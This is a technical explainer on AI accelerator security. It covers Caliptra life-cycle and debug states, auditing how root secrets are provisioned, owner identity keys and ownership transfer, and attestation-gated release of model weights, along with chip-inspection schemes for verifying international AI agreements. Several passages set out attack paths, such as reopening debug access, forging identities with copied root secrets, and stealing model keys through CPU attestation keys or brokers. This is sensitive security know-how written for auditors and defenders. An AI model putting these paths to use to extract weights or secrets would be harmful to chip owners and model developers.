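Engineers need wide access to a new chip to find faults, but that access could also expose the chip's secrets. Caliptra controls access through a series of one-way life-cycle states, and most moves between them require a token, which works like a password. The table below combines the access rules from the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide with suggested checks.

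| Transition | Effect on access | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw to test-unlocked | Opens Caliptra's processors and the chip's internal test circuits | All fuses were blank beforehand, and nobody wrote a root secret in this state |
| Test-unlocked to test-locked, and back | Closes test access, then reopens it with one of seven tokens | Who holds the tokens, and whether the number of reopenings matches the log |
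| Test to manufacturing | Closes the test circuits and access to the processors | A debug probe can no longer read memory before the chip generates its secret |
| Manufacturing to manufacturing debug | Reopens the processors | No chip that shipped was in this mode while generating its secret |
| Manufacturing to production | Leaves only the life-cycle controller accessible | The root secret's fuses are locked, and the debug keys in the fuses are the approved ones |
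| Production to production debug | Reopens the processors to someone with an authorised private key | Who holds the private keys, what each permits, and whether the chip erases its secrets first |
| Production to return for repair (RMA) | Reopens the processors and the test circuits | Who holds the token, and whether the chip can still use its root secret |
| Any state to scrap | Erases the secrets in the fuses, with no token required | The fuses are actually blank, and the manufacturer has revoked the certificate |

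A chip in the production state is closed to debugging, but not permanently. The fuses can hold hashes of eight public keys, and holders of the matching private keys can reopen debugging on chips customers already have, with up to eight levels of privilege. A vendor that says it has permanently disabled debugging should therefore explain what it did with these eight fields and with the repair token.

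The guide also has a state called production-end, which it describes in one place as a normal state for a working chip and in another as the end of the chip's functional life. An auditor would need the chip maker to say which meaning is correct.

The guide is also unclear about the manufacturing state. Its text says debug access opens again there, but in its access table Caliptra's processors stay closed unless someone enters the separate debug mode. The text also says the factory injects the root secret's fuses in this state, but in the guide's sequence of steps Caliptra programs them itself. An auditor shouldn't rely on a word like "inject" to determine which of the two programs the fuses.

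An auditor can settle most of these questions by testing real chips in each state. The auditor can connect a debug probe, try to read memory and the secret fuses, and try again after each transition. These tests show that the documented commands no longer work, but they can't rule out an undocumented one. To look for one, the auditor has to go back to the source and the layout.

### Watching the provisioning line

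The CHIPS Alliance guide excludes the security of the factory's provisioning equipment, so the auditor has to devise these checks. A simple one is to disconnect the test machine from every other computer and run some blank chips through it. If the chips still report that they have a root secret, no server supplied it during the test.

The machine could have a stock of secrets on its own disk, though, so the auditor should also record everything the machine sends to the chips. If the chips generate their own secrets, the recording should contain commands, settings and serial numbers, but no long random number that the auditor can't account for. Some long random numbers are legitimate, such as the token for the manufacturing debug mode, but that token is 64 bytes long, the same length as the root secret's field in the fuses, so the auditor has to trace each such number to its place in the chip.

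Someone could of course run the line honestly for the auditor and differently the next day. For all the other days there are only logs. For each chip, a useful log records:

- the time of each life-cycle transition;
- the version of the software on the test machine;
- the fuse controller's address and the random number generator's mode when the chip made its secret;
- whether generation succeeded, and where the chip went if it didn't.

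The auditor can then pick some failed chips from the log and ask to see them. If the factory shipped them instead of scrapping them, someone may have made them usable by injecting a secret.

Logs can show that a factory followed its procedure consistently, and gaps in them often reveal where it didn't, but they can't show what a compromised machine left out. Copying each entry to a separate system that the test house's staff can't edit at least prevents anyone from rewriting the record later.

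### What the CA's records add

The CA's records are useful here because a different group of people usually keeps them. Matching certificates to chips can expose extra or substituted ones, and the times can say something about where a key came from. With on-chip generation, the events have to happen in this order:

`chip generates secret → CA receives request → CA signs certificate`

If the CA signed a certificate before the chip reported that it had a secret, the key pair already existed somewhere else. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should check that the clocks used for the two timestamps agree. A certificate signed after the chip's report proves much less, because a factory could inject a key and request the certificate a minute later.

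Copying a private key leaves no trace in the CA's records, because the CA receives only the public key. A weak generator also leaves no trace there unless it is bad enough to produce duplicate keys.

An auditor can therefore reject the vendor's claim on a single piece of evidence, such as a certificate that predates its key or a file of secrets on a test machine, but accepting the claim always involves some judgement. A careful auditor would state which design version, factory, production lots and dates the opinion covers, and which parts of the chip nobody examined. Customers should be suspicious of an opinion on "the product" in general.

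### Apple's inspection of its own servers

Apple described one of the more elaborate inspection regimes in 2024, when it announced Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. Apple said that it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. It checks the servers again when they arrive at the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process.

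Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. The keys derive from the root secret in the server's Secure Enclave, and a user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate. The certificate is therefore evidence of a physical inspection as well as of the chip's origin. An intruder who swapped a server on its way to the data centre would also have to get the replacement through the second check.

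Apple's method avoids the problems of sampling because it inspects every server and destroys none, but it doesn't examine the inside of the silicon. Images of a server's components could reveal an added or replaced part, but not altered transistors. Apple also designs the chip, runs the data centre and issues the certificates. The outside observer can confirm that Apple followed the procedure, but this gives little assurance to a customer who distrusts Apple's chip design.

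### When a government distrusts the designer

Governments may one day want to verify each other's promises about AI, and one might have to rely on signed reports from chips its rival designed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme for verifying limits on training large models. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the records and look for signs of tampering.

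Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip. His formula for the number of inspections has the same form as the one for opening chips. He estimates that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations, anywhere among ten million chips, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector carried out 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

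The numbers are manageable because a large training run leaves traces on many of the thousands of chips it uses. But one copied key may be enough to forge a chip's identity.

Shavit's inspectors look mainly for tampering by the chip's owner. If the designer built in a weakness, every chip has it, so comparing a suspect chip with a new one shows no difference. He notes that the chip maker and the owner might together produce firmware that disables the logging, and says that gaining confidence in the firmware may be important when the owner is a powerful state.

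A distrustful government could have its own engineers review the source, pick chips at random from the production line and open them in its own laboratory. It could contribute half the randomness for each root secret, as in Google's method of combining two sources, so that a weak generator on the chip would not let the designer guess the secret. It could also certify the chips' keys itself. But a hidden circuit that leaks the finished secret would defeat both the added randomness and the extra certificate, so the government's protection would depend on its laboratory finding that circuit.

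Another approach is to depend less on the accelerator. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

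A separate device would also need a trustworthy key, so an auditor would still have to check whether that key could be trusted, but on a much simpler chip. The two governments could design the chip together and have it made on an older process. Bellemare lists open manufacturing kits for features of 90 to 180 nanometres, far coarser than those of a modern accelerator. A laboratory could photograph such a chip and compare it with its design much more easily, and each side could afford to open many of them.

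## Taking ownership of a delivered accelerator

A buyer usually can't find out whether someone copied an accelerator's root secret before delivery, but can make a copy much less useful. Caliptra reserves fuses for randomness that the owner adds after the chip arrives. The chip derives a second identity key, the owner identity key, from both the factory secret and this randomness, so a thief would need both to reproduce it. Because the factory identity can't be renewed, CHIPS Alliance wants owners to depend on it as little as possible once a chip is in service.

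### Adding randomness after delivery

The procedure has five steps:

1. The owner instructs the chip to burn new random bits, which CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy, into the reserved fuses.
2. The owner restarts the chip.
3. The boot code derives a new owner identity key and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key.
4. The owner checks the certificate and records the new public key in a register.
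5. From then on, the owner accepts an attestation report only if its certificate chain runs through the registered key.

In simplified notation, the chip calculates:

```
L      = KDF(C, E)
(o, O) = KeyGen(L)
```

C is the intermediate secret that the chip derives from its root secret. E is the owner's randomness, and o and O are the private and public owner identity keys. The attestation keys are derived from L and the firmware measurements, so they change too.

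An owner who leaves the fuses empty still gets an owner identity key. The chip uses whatever value the fuses contain, which could be all zeros or all ones, so the key is no better protected than the factory identity.

The buyer should find out where the random bits come from, because a chip whose generator produced a weak root secret will probably produce weak bits again. If the bits come from the buyer's equipment, the buyer has to make sure that equipment keeps no copy. Thales, which sells key-management hardware, lists a requirement that the bits come from a secure generator seeded by a source that meets SP 800-90B.

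### What a stolen root secret is still good for

Suppose a technician at the test house copies one accelerator's root secret in March, and the buyer installs the chip in June. The technician also knows which firmware the chip runs.

| What the thief wants | Before the buyer adds randomness | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The device identity key | Can compute it | Can compute it |
| The chip's own owner identity key | Can compute it | Can't, without E |
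| The chip's own attestation keys | Can compute them | Can't, without E |
| A false owner identity key with a valid factory signature | Can make one | Can make one |
| A false report that passes a check of the factory identity only | Can make one | Can make one |
| A false report that passes a check against the registered key | Can make one | Can't, without E |

The new randomness does not protect the buyer unless the buyer also changes the check, because the thief still has the device identity key and can use it to certify any owner identity key. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to accept another owner identity key certified by the device identity key unless the chip repeats the whole installation procedure.

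The thief can also try to guess E, just as they could guess a weak root secret. If the buyer added only 64 bits, a thousand machines each testing a billion guesses per second would find E in at most about seven months, but 128 bits would be far too many to guess.

### Protecting the first registration

The process is most vulnerable when the buyer records the new key. An attacker who already has the root secret can intercept the registration request, make their own key pair, sign its certificate with the device identity key and send the certificate back. Because the certificate is valid, the buyer would trust the attacker's key instead of the chip's.

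CHIPS Alliance concludes that the factory identity can't be the only evidence at this stage, and that the installation procedure must resist a remote attacker who sits between the chip and the owner. It leaves the details to the owner. One workable procedure uses a direct connection:

1. Put the accelerator in a server that has no network connection, including through its management controller, and start the server from the buyer's own clean software.
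2. Compare the serial number on the board with the delivery record, and check the factory certificate.
3. Record the owner identity key that the chip has before any change.
4. Add the randomness and restart the chip.
5. Confirm that the owner identity key is different. If it isn't, the fuses may not have accepted the new bits.
6. Send the chip a random number and check its signed reply. This shows that something in the server holds the new private key.
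7. Restart once more, confirm that the key stays the same, and copy it to the register on removable media.

Registering a large order is manageable. A buyer with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers to register. At 15 minutes per server, five benches working in parallel would finish in about 63 hours.

A buyer who can't handle servers one at a time could connect a whole rack to an isolated network, with only a registration computer attached. That computer and the switch need as much care as the accelerators, because malware on either could substitute keys. As a spot check, staff can turn off one server and confirm that challenges to its eight keys, and no others, go unanswered. This would expose an impostor elsewhere on the network but not one inside the same server.

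Neither arrangement stops an employee from registering a key held on a laptop. A two-person check makes this harder. One person reads the hash of the new key at the bench, another uses a separate machine to compare it with the register entry, and the register accepts the entry only if both approve. The same rule should apply to later changes, because someone who can edit the register alone could substitute their own key without stealing the accelerator's secret.

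These procedures assume that the thief is somewhere else, but he could put the copied secret into a counterfeit device and have it delivered in place of the real chip. Inspecting the board and running a demanding workload would expose a crude fake, but might miss a genuine accelerator with a hidden device attached.

Buyers can start from a stronger position if the vendor builds the chips specifically for them. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, describes how the vendor then collects each chip's certificate request and sends it securely to the buyer, who certifies the chip's identity on arrival. The buyer no longer relies on the vendor's CA, but the vendor still uses its own equipment to oversee the creation of the root secret. Chips for the open market arrive with the vendor's certificate, and the buyer can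 add only the extra randomness.

An owner may also want its own CA to sign the new owner identity key. Caliptra doesn't generate a signing request for that key, so CHIPS Alliance leaves owners to devise their own method.

### How often a chip can get a new identity

The reserved fuses are few, and the documents differ on how they are divided. The version 2.0 specification lists four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots later. Another CHIPS Alliance edition lists two 16-byte slots in both places. The CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide's fuse map for the later Caliptra Subsystem 2.1.1 has four separate 8-byte fields. A buyer should follow the actual chip's fuse map, since a chip maker can adapt the reference map.

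The total is 32 bytes, or 256 bits, in every version. If each change uses 128 bits, a chip can get a strong new identity twice. Using one 8-byte field at a time would allow four changes, each with only 64 new bits. That may be too few if an earlier owner has the root secret and kept a copy of the existing bits.

CHIPS Alliance expects that a second-hand buyer may find no free slots. The chip still works, but its owner identity key then depends only on secrets that predate the sale. Somebody could also use up the slots between the factory and the first buyer, so the buyer of a new chip should insist on empty slots.

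### OpenTitan makes a new secret for each owner

OpenTitan avoids this shortage by keeping the owner's secret in flash memory, which the chip can rewrite. In the procedure described in OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip erases the old owner's data, draws a new owner root secret from its own random number generator and installs the new owner's public keys. It calculates the next layer of keys roughly as follows:

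`owner key = KDF(creator key, owner secret, software value)`

The creator key comes from secrets that the chip maker, which OpenTitan calls the Silicon Creator, provisioned at the factory. A thief who copied those secrets can't calculate the owner key without the new owner secret.

The first registration still needs protection because the factory identity, called the Creator Identity, certifies the new owner identity, and a thief with the factory secrets could certify a false one. The owner also has to trust the chip maker's firmware, which creates the owner secret. A malicious version signed by the chip maker could generate a predictable secret.

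A newer draft from OpenTitan divides the owner's authority among several keys. The owner key signs the chip's configuration and is the most valuable, so an owner might keep it in an offline HSM that needs several people to operate. An unlock key releases the chip for a change, an activation key completes the change, and application keys sign firmware. The owner can disable the unlock key altogether or restrict it to changes that keep the same owner, so that a thief who stole it couldn't transfer the chip to someone else.

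### Firmware with two signatures

An owner identity key identifies the chip, but the owner may also want to approve what the chip runs. In Caliptra, the vendor and the owner both sign the root of trust's firmware. If the chip has a hash of the owner's public key in its fuses, it refuses firmware without both signatures. Someone who steals the vendor's signing key then can't load new firmware on that owner's chips, and the owner can't load firmware that the vendor hasn't signed.

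If the fuses contain no hash of the owner's public key, the chip takes that key from the firmware file. Anyone can then add a second signature to vendor-signed firmware, and the chip will run it. The chip still includes the owner's key in its measurements, so a remote checker can notice an unfamiliar key.

In the reference fuse map, the factory sets the owner's hash before the chip leaves its manufacturing state. This suits a company that orders its own chips better than one that buys from stock. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so the chip is also tied to one owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a post about reusing data-centre hardware, argues that permanent owner keys prevent secure resale and complicate repair. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, requires that secure boot allow a complete transfer of control.

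### Locking a chip and letting it go

NVIDIA engineers wrote the Open Compute Project's specification for transferring a device to a new owner, *Device Ownership Transfer*, and CHIPS Alliance is implementing it in Caliptra. The owner has two key pairs. The code key signs firmware, and the lock key controls who may change the code key. A CHIPS Alliance technical document with the same title describes how the chip keeps track of both keys without permanently burning either into fuses.

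The server's management controller first installs the owner's public keys in temporary storage, where they last until the power goes off. To make them permanent, the owner signs a lock command. The chip writes the keys to ordinary flash memory with this tag, and blows one fuse:

`tag = HMAC(KDF(R, n), keys)`

R is a secret unique to the chip, and n is the number of fuses the chip has blown for ownership changes, including the new one. At each start, the chip recalculates the tag and accepts the keys only if it matches. To unlock the chip, the owner signs a challenge with the lock key, and the chip blows another fuse. The old tag then no longer matches, so nobody can restore the previous owner by copying the old record back.

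Under CHIPS Alliance's rule, N fuses allow N changes, so 128 fuses allow 64 rounds of locking and unlocking, at two changes per round. Its own example gives 128 rounds, apparently by mistake. Control of the firmware can therefore pass to a new owner dozens of times, although the chip's identity can change only a few times.

An unlocked chip belongs to whoever claims it first, because installing the first key needs no authorisation. The specification allows this to make transfers simpler, and relies on attestation and recovery to deal with the risk. A buyer should lock the chip during the same protected session as the first registration. An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can install only the lock key, which at least stops others from claiming the chip.

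The specification also lets the owner choose the unlock challenge. A fixed value saves work on a large fleet, but anyone who records the signed answer can reuse it on every chip locked with the same key and value. A fresh random number prevents this reuse.

### Resale, repair and return

The owner's keys and the chip's secrets end up in different places depending on how the chip leaves:

| Event | Caliptra with ownership transfer | OpenTitan |
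|---|---|---|
| Resale | The seller unlocks the chip and cuts its power. The buyer installs new code and lock keys, but the seller's randomness stays in the fuses. | The seller unlocks the chip for anyone or for one named buyer. The buyer installs new keys, and the chip replaces the owner secret. |
| Return to the maker, unlocked | The maker receives a chip with no owner keys and can resell it. | The maker can approve the next owner without involving the previous one. |
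| Return to the maker, still locked | The maker can remove the owner's keys with an override key, unless the chip has this feature disabled. | The maker can't unlock the chip. |
| Return to the owner after repair | The owner installs its keys again and repeats the registration, preferably with new randomness. | If the owner had unlocked the chip, it takes ownership again and the chip makes a new owner secret. |

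In each case, the maker keeps its firmware-signing key and its CA. The seller keeps its own private keys, but they no longer control the chip once the transfer is complete.

OpenTitan's option of naming the buyer is safer for shipping. The chip stores a fingerprint of the buyer's public key, so a thief who intercepts the package can't take ownership of the chip. A Caliptra chip shipped unlocked lacks this protection.

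Caliptra's override key provides a way to recover if an owner loses the lock key, but the owner depends on the maker to guard the override key. Someone who stole it and had access to the chip could damage the ownership record in flash, start the recovery procedure and clear the owner's keys. The thief wouldn't gain the owner's identity, and a check of the owner's key would reveal the change. The specification lets makers offer a way to disable the override, but an owner who disables it and then loses the lock key may have a chip that nobody can repair.

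CHIPS Alliance warns that the added randomness doesn't protect against someone who obtains the fuse data after the owner has programmed it, for example while the chip is away for repair. The owner should therefore stop accepting the chip's registered key before sending the chip for repair. After any transfer, the new owner should also set its own minimum firmware version. Under the Open Compute Project specification, a transfer resets the minimum to the maker's baseline, which might let the chip accept an old version with known flaws.

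### What the owner's key can't fix

The certificate for an owner identity key, like the one for the factory key, effectively never expires, and Caliptra has no general service for revoking it. The owner can remove the key from its own list of accepted keys, or revoke a certificate authority higher in the chain, which would affect every other chip that depends on that authority. A company that uses someone else's list relies on the list's operator to remove bad keys promptly.

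Taking ownership also doesn't protect against a flawed or malicious chip. A hidden circuit that leaks the root secret could leak the new randomness too. Backdoored firmware could copy model weights while the chip is using them, without any identity key.

Requiring the owner's signature as a second signature helps against bad vendor firmware only if the owner has a reason to withhold it. An owner with the source code can inspect it and check that it builds to the same file the vendor supplied. With closed firmware, the owner can delay an update and compare its hash with the hashes of other customers' copies, which might expose a version made for one target. If every customer receives the same back door, the hashes will match and the owner will probably sign the update.

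### What buyers can get today

It is unconfirmed whether any AI accelerator on general sale lets its buyer add randomness, register an owner identity key and require a second firmware signature. Caliptra's documents can't settle this, because each chip maker decides which fuses and commands its customers can use. CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. It also lists GPUs among Caliptra's targets and NVIDIA among Caliptra's founding companies. None of these statements identifies an accelerator that gives buyers all three controls.

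For the cloud companies' own chips, the cloud company is the owner. A tenant would need the company to publish its registered keys, and would have to trust it to register only real chips. The Open Compute Project specification suggests that a tenant could hold the code key while the owner keeps the lock key, which would give the tenant some control over firmware, but it describes this idea as still under discussion.

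In the NVIDIA H100 certificate chain that Gu and colleagues extracted, the factory's device identity key directly certifies the attestation key, with no owner identity key between them. A buyer therefore has no owner identity key to register from that chain, though NVIDIA might offer other controls that the chain doesn't show.

Before ordering, a buyer should ask the vendor:

- how many bits of randomness the buyer can add, and whether any slots are already full;
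- whether the chip or outside equipment generates those bits;
- whether attestation reports include an owner identity key;
- whether the chip can require the buyer's signature on firmware, and who can override that requirement.

If the vendor offers none of these controls, the buyer can still have its own CA sign the factory identity key, but a thief with a copy of the root secret could then impersonate the chip.

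## Releasing model weights to a verified accelerator

A developer can use attestation to control where a model runs, by releasing the model key only to a machine that passes.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, the data owner wants to hide the prompts and answers, and the service provider wants to assure both owners that it can't see the weights or the data. Some machine has to receive the key, because inference needs the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but according to the paper, it is too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

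### From the developer's HSM to the GPU

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a procedure for releasing keys to a confidential VM. The sequence below adds the developer's preparation and the final transfer to the GPU. It also adds a single-use challenge and a temporary key pair, both safeguards from the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard from September 2026.

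1. The developer generates a symmetric model key, encrypts the weights with it and keeps it in an HSM. The encrypted file can then cross ordinary networks and sit on the operator's disks.
2. The operator starts a confidential VM containing the approved serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. A small program in the VM, the attestation agent, contacts the key broker.
3. The broker replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
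4. The VM creates a temporary key pair. The agent collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU, tied to the random number, the software's measurement and the temporary public key.
5. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which checks them.
6. If they pass, the agent receives a token and uses it to request the model key. The broker encrypts the key to the VM's temporary public key and sends it.
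7. The VM decrypts the model key, and then the weights, inside its protected memory.
8. The VM encrypts the weights again under the session keys it shares with the GPU and sends them across. The GPU decrypts them.

In simplified notation, steps 4 to 6 are:

```
(t, T)  = KeyGen(r)
reports = Sign(measurements, challenge, T)
sealed  = Encrypt(T, M)
```

M is the model key, t and T are the temporary private and public keys, and r is randomness drawn inside the VM. Because the reports cover T, an eavesdropper who relays them can't substitute a different public key. But if r is predictable, anyone who recorded the broker's reply can work out t and decrypt M. The secrecy of M therefore depends on the CPU's random number generator, however well the GPU generated its own root secret. Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage the generator in an Intel CPU.

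A model key has to leave its HSM, unlike a CA's signing key, which can stay there permanently. Ideally, the HSM encrypts the model key to T before releasing it, so the broker's software never handles it unencrypted. Fortanix (2025), a data-security company, announced a product with NVIDIA that combines CPU and GPU attestation with what it calls "HSM-gated key release". A customer of any such product should ask whether the broker ever holds the unencrypted key in memory, where the broker's administrators could copy it.

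The developer can't simply encrypt the weights to one chip. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that operators constantly start and stop machines, and that the key protecting a VM's memory is temporary. A long-lived secret therefore has to work on many machines. A developer could use a different model key for each customer, but every file would still contain the same weights. Separate keys would mainly help the developer identify whose key had leaked.

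### How a broker verifies the reports

Intel (2026) documents a service that checks both halves of the evidence. It verifies the CPU's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The fields in Intel's sample result show what the GPU check covers:

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| The report contains the expected random number | A replay of an old report |
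| The signature and certificate chain are valid | A report from a key that NVIDIA's CA hierarchy doesn't vouch for |
| A live query returns "good" for the certificates | A certificate that NVIDIA has revoked |
| Measurements match signed reference files for the driver and the GPU's boot firmware | Altered or unknown software |
| Secure boot is on and debugging is off | A GPU in an unsafe mode |

Intel's result also has a single true-or-false value for all the GPUs in a request, up to eight, which Intel recommends as the main field for a pass-or-fail policy. A true value means that the GPUs passed NVIDIA's checks, but not that they are the ones the developer expected to use. The sample also includes an identifier for each device, so a broker could compare the GPUs with a register of approved chips and reject any that aren't listed, even if they are genuine.

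Reference measurements need maintenance. In the sample, the GPU's certificate expires in 9999, but the certificates for the reference files expire in 2027. A firmware update also changes the measurements, and the broker will refuse the updated machine until somebody changes the policy. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, this dependence may be a significant obstacle to adoption. The developer should approve the new measurements before the operator installs the update and remove the old ones afterwards, because a broker that still accepts the old version will release the key to machines with flaws the update was meant to fix.

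A verifier failure can also block a release. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns no result, and the random number may expire during a long delay. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still needs reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA.

### The model key goes to the CPU's side

In the procedure above, the broker delivers the model key to a component inside the guest VM. NVIDIA likewise writes in its account of Blackwell's performance that model decryption keys can go to the confidential VM once it has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* also describes releasing keys into protected memory.

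The GPU's identity key certifies the key that signs the GPU's report, but it never decrypts the model key. The GPU receives the weights encrypted under separate session keys. The broker relies on the CPU's report to establish that the temporary public key belongs to a protected VM, so the confidentiality of the weights depends on the CPU maker's secrets as well as the GPU maker's.

| Key the thief has copied | What the thief can imitate | What the thief gets |
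|---|---|---|
| The CPU's attestation key | A confidential VM running approved software | The model key, which opens every file encrypted under it |
| The GPU's identity key | An approved GPU connected to a real confidential VM | The weights that the VM sends to it, but not the model key |
| The signing key of the service that verifies both reports | A passing result for any machine | The model key |
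| The signing key for reference measurements | Approval of altered firmware | Whatever the altered firmware can leak |

In the first case, the thief may also have to supply a GPU report, perhaps from a real GPU he owns. In the second, he must connect the imitation to the host, which a dishonest data-centre operator could do.

Suppose a GPU generated its root secret internally, but the CPU's maker injected the CPU's secrets and kept a file of them. A thief with that file could obtain the model key without knowing any of the GPU's secrets. If each chip's secret had an independent 2 per cent chance of having leaked, the chance of at least one leak would be just under 4 per cent. Eliminating the risk of a GPU leak would reduce this only to 2 per cent. A developer therefore needs Intel or AMD to answer the same questions as NVIDIA about key origin, certification and factory records.

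The CPU's protection can also fail without a stolen key. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's confidential VMs and four on flaws in Intel's. They warn that anyone who compromises the VM effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, since the VM has full authority to configure the GPU and holds the code and data before they reach it.

Huawei's ASCEND-CC prototype, which needs no confidential VM, avoids this dependence, but the model owner then relies entirely on one chip maker.

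### Where the weights are unencrypted

| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | Unencrypted, at least until the developer encrypts the file |
| The data centre's disks and storage network | Encrypted under the model key |
| The confidential VM | Readable by software in the VM; the CPU encrypts them on their way to the memory chips |
| The shared buffer in host memory and the link to the GPU | Encrypted under session keys |
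| The GPU's memory | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
| NVLink connections between Blackwell GPUs | Any weights that cross them are encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. Gu and colleagues, who ran their experiments on the H100, write that the GPU can work only on plaintext. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantees held and measured only their effect on performance.

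A device can't read a confidential VM's private memory, so the VM encrypts the weights there and copies the result to a shared buffer outside, where the GPU fetches it. Asad and Grunseid measured this path at about 10 gigabytes per second for one B200. A model with 397 billion parameters at eight bits each occupies about 397 gigabytes, so eight GPUs would need about five seconds to load equal shares in parallel, or about 40 seconds to load them one after another. Reading the file from disk and decrypting it under the model key would add to either time.

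After the VM loads the weights onto the accelerator, it may still have the model key and a copy of the weights. Whether it erases them depends on the serving software, which the developer has to review. Attestation can confirm that the VM started with the approved program, but if that program has an export function, it can still send out the weights after passing every check.

### Choosing who holds the model key

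The developer doesn't have to keep the key. Here "copy" means obtaining it without going through the verified VM. The table applies when the key holder also controls the broker.

| Holder of the model key | Who can copy it | Who can withhold it | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer encrypts its original weights again |
| Cloud operator | The operator | The operator | The developer has to send a newly encrypted copy |
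| Customer | The customer | The customer | The same, but any fine-tuned weights that exist only under that key are gone |
| Two parties, each with one share | Neither alone | Either | Losing one share destroys the key |
| Three parties, any two of whom can rebuild it | Any two together | Any two together | One lost share does no harm |

If the operator holds the key, the encryption protects the weights from outsiders but not from the operator, which also has the encrypted file and can decrypt it without attestation. Letting the customer hold the key has the same weakness for a developer that wants to protect its model from the customer, but it makes sense for a company running its own model on rented machines.

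Losing the key is usually an inconvenience, because the developer still has the original weights. The loss is serious when a customer has trained the model further on private data inside the confidential VM and saved the result only in encrypted form. That customer needs a backup of the key, and each backup is another place someone could steal it from.

A key can be split between two parties so that neither share alone reveals anything about it. If the key is 1011, one party gets a random number, such as 0110, and the other gets 1101, which has a one wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. Each party can check the VM's reports independently and send its share encrypted to the VM's temporary public key. The complete key then exists only in the VM, if whoever made the shares erased the original.

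When a developer places a very valuable model in someone else's data centre, sole custody of the key is simple and limits how many people could steal the model. But the customer then depends on the developer whenever a server restarts. A customer who can't accept this could ask for two-of-three custody, in which the developer, the customer and an escrow company each hold one share of the key. The developer would have to accept that the customer and the escrow company could together recover the key without the developer.

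None of these arrangements guarantees service. NVIDIA acknowledges that an infrastructure operator can refuse to run a workload or shut it down. The chip makers can also prevent new releases by revoking a certificate or failing to verify a report.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, designed the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) for developers who send weights to machines they don't control. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence required from the hardware.

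In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains that the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. Their signatures show that they agreed to the conditions, but don't divide the key between them. A custodian who runs the service on an ordinary server could probably copy the key regardless of what the manifest requires.

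The broker must also be configured in advance to trust a particular manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive manifest and sign it with two keys of his own, and the signatures would be valid. Siddique's example prevents this by recording the approved manifest's identity at the broker.

WCM requires the serving software to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and to stop serving and wipe the key if a renewal fails. With a one-hour interval, an honest machine would stop within an hour of the builder withdrawing permission, but a broker outage of more than an hour could also stop every machine. The software needs a reliable clock, since an operator who could slow the clock might delay the deadline. Siddique cautions that a state change in a Python program can't prove that a production system has erased the key from memory.

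According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help outsiders check that the distributed program came from the published source, but they don't test the hardware.

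The 91 tests in the public materials cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. All 91 pass, but they use invented certificate authorities and leave out the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. The public quickstart runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

Siddique ran a similar software example twice. The broker released the key when the reported measurement was on the approved list and refused when it was not. These runs are useful evidence that the policy code works, but they don't show whether a real H100 would keep the weights secret. He describes the 91 passes as a self-test, not independent certification. A developer who wants to use WCM should repeat the whole exchange on the intended hardware and include reports that should be rejected.

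### Google's TPU 8tx

In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which connects Google's AI accelerators to AMD Epyc CPUs. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google and AMD call it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. AMD's confidential-VM technology checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before letting it access protected memory directly.

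Direct access would remove the need for the shared buffer that the H100 uses. It would also make the identity check more important, because a fake accelerator that passed the check could read whatever protected memory the VM had opened to it.

AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in host memory and in transit, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. Under this wording, the weights could still be unencrypted in the TPU's own memory, as they are in the H100's.

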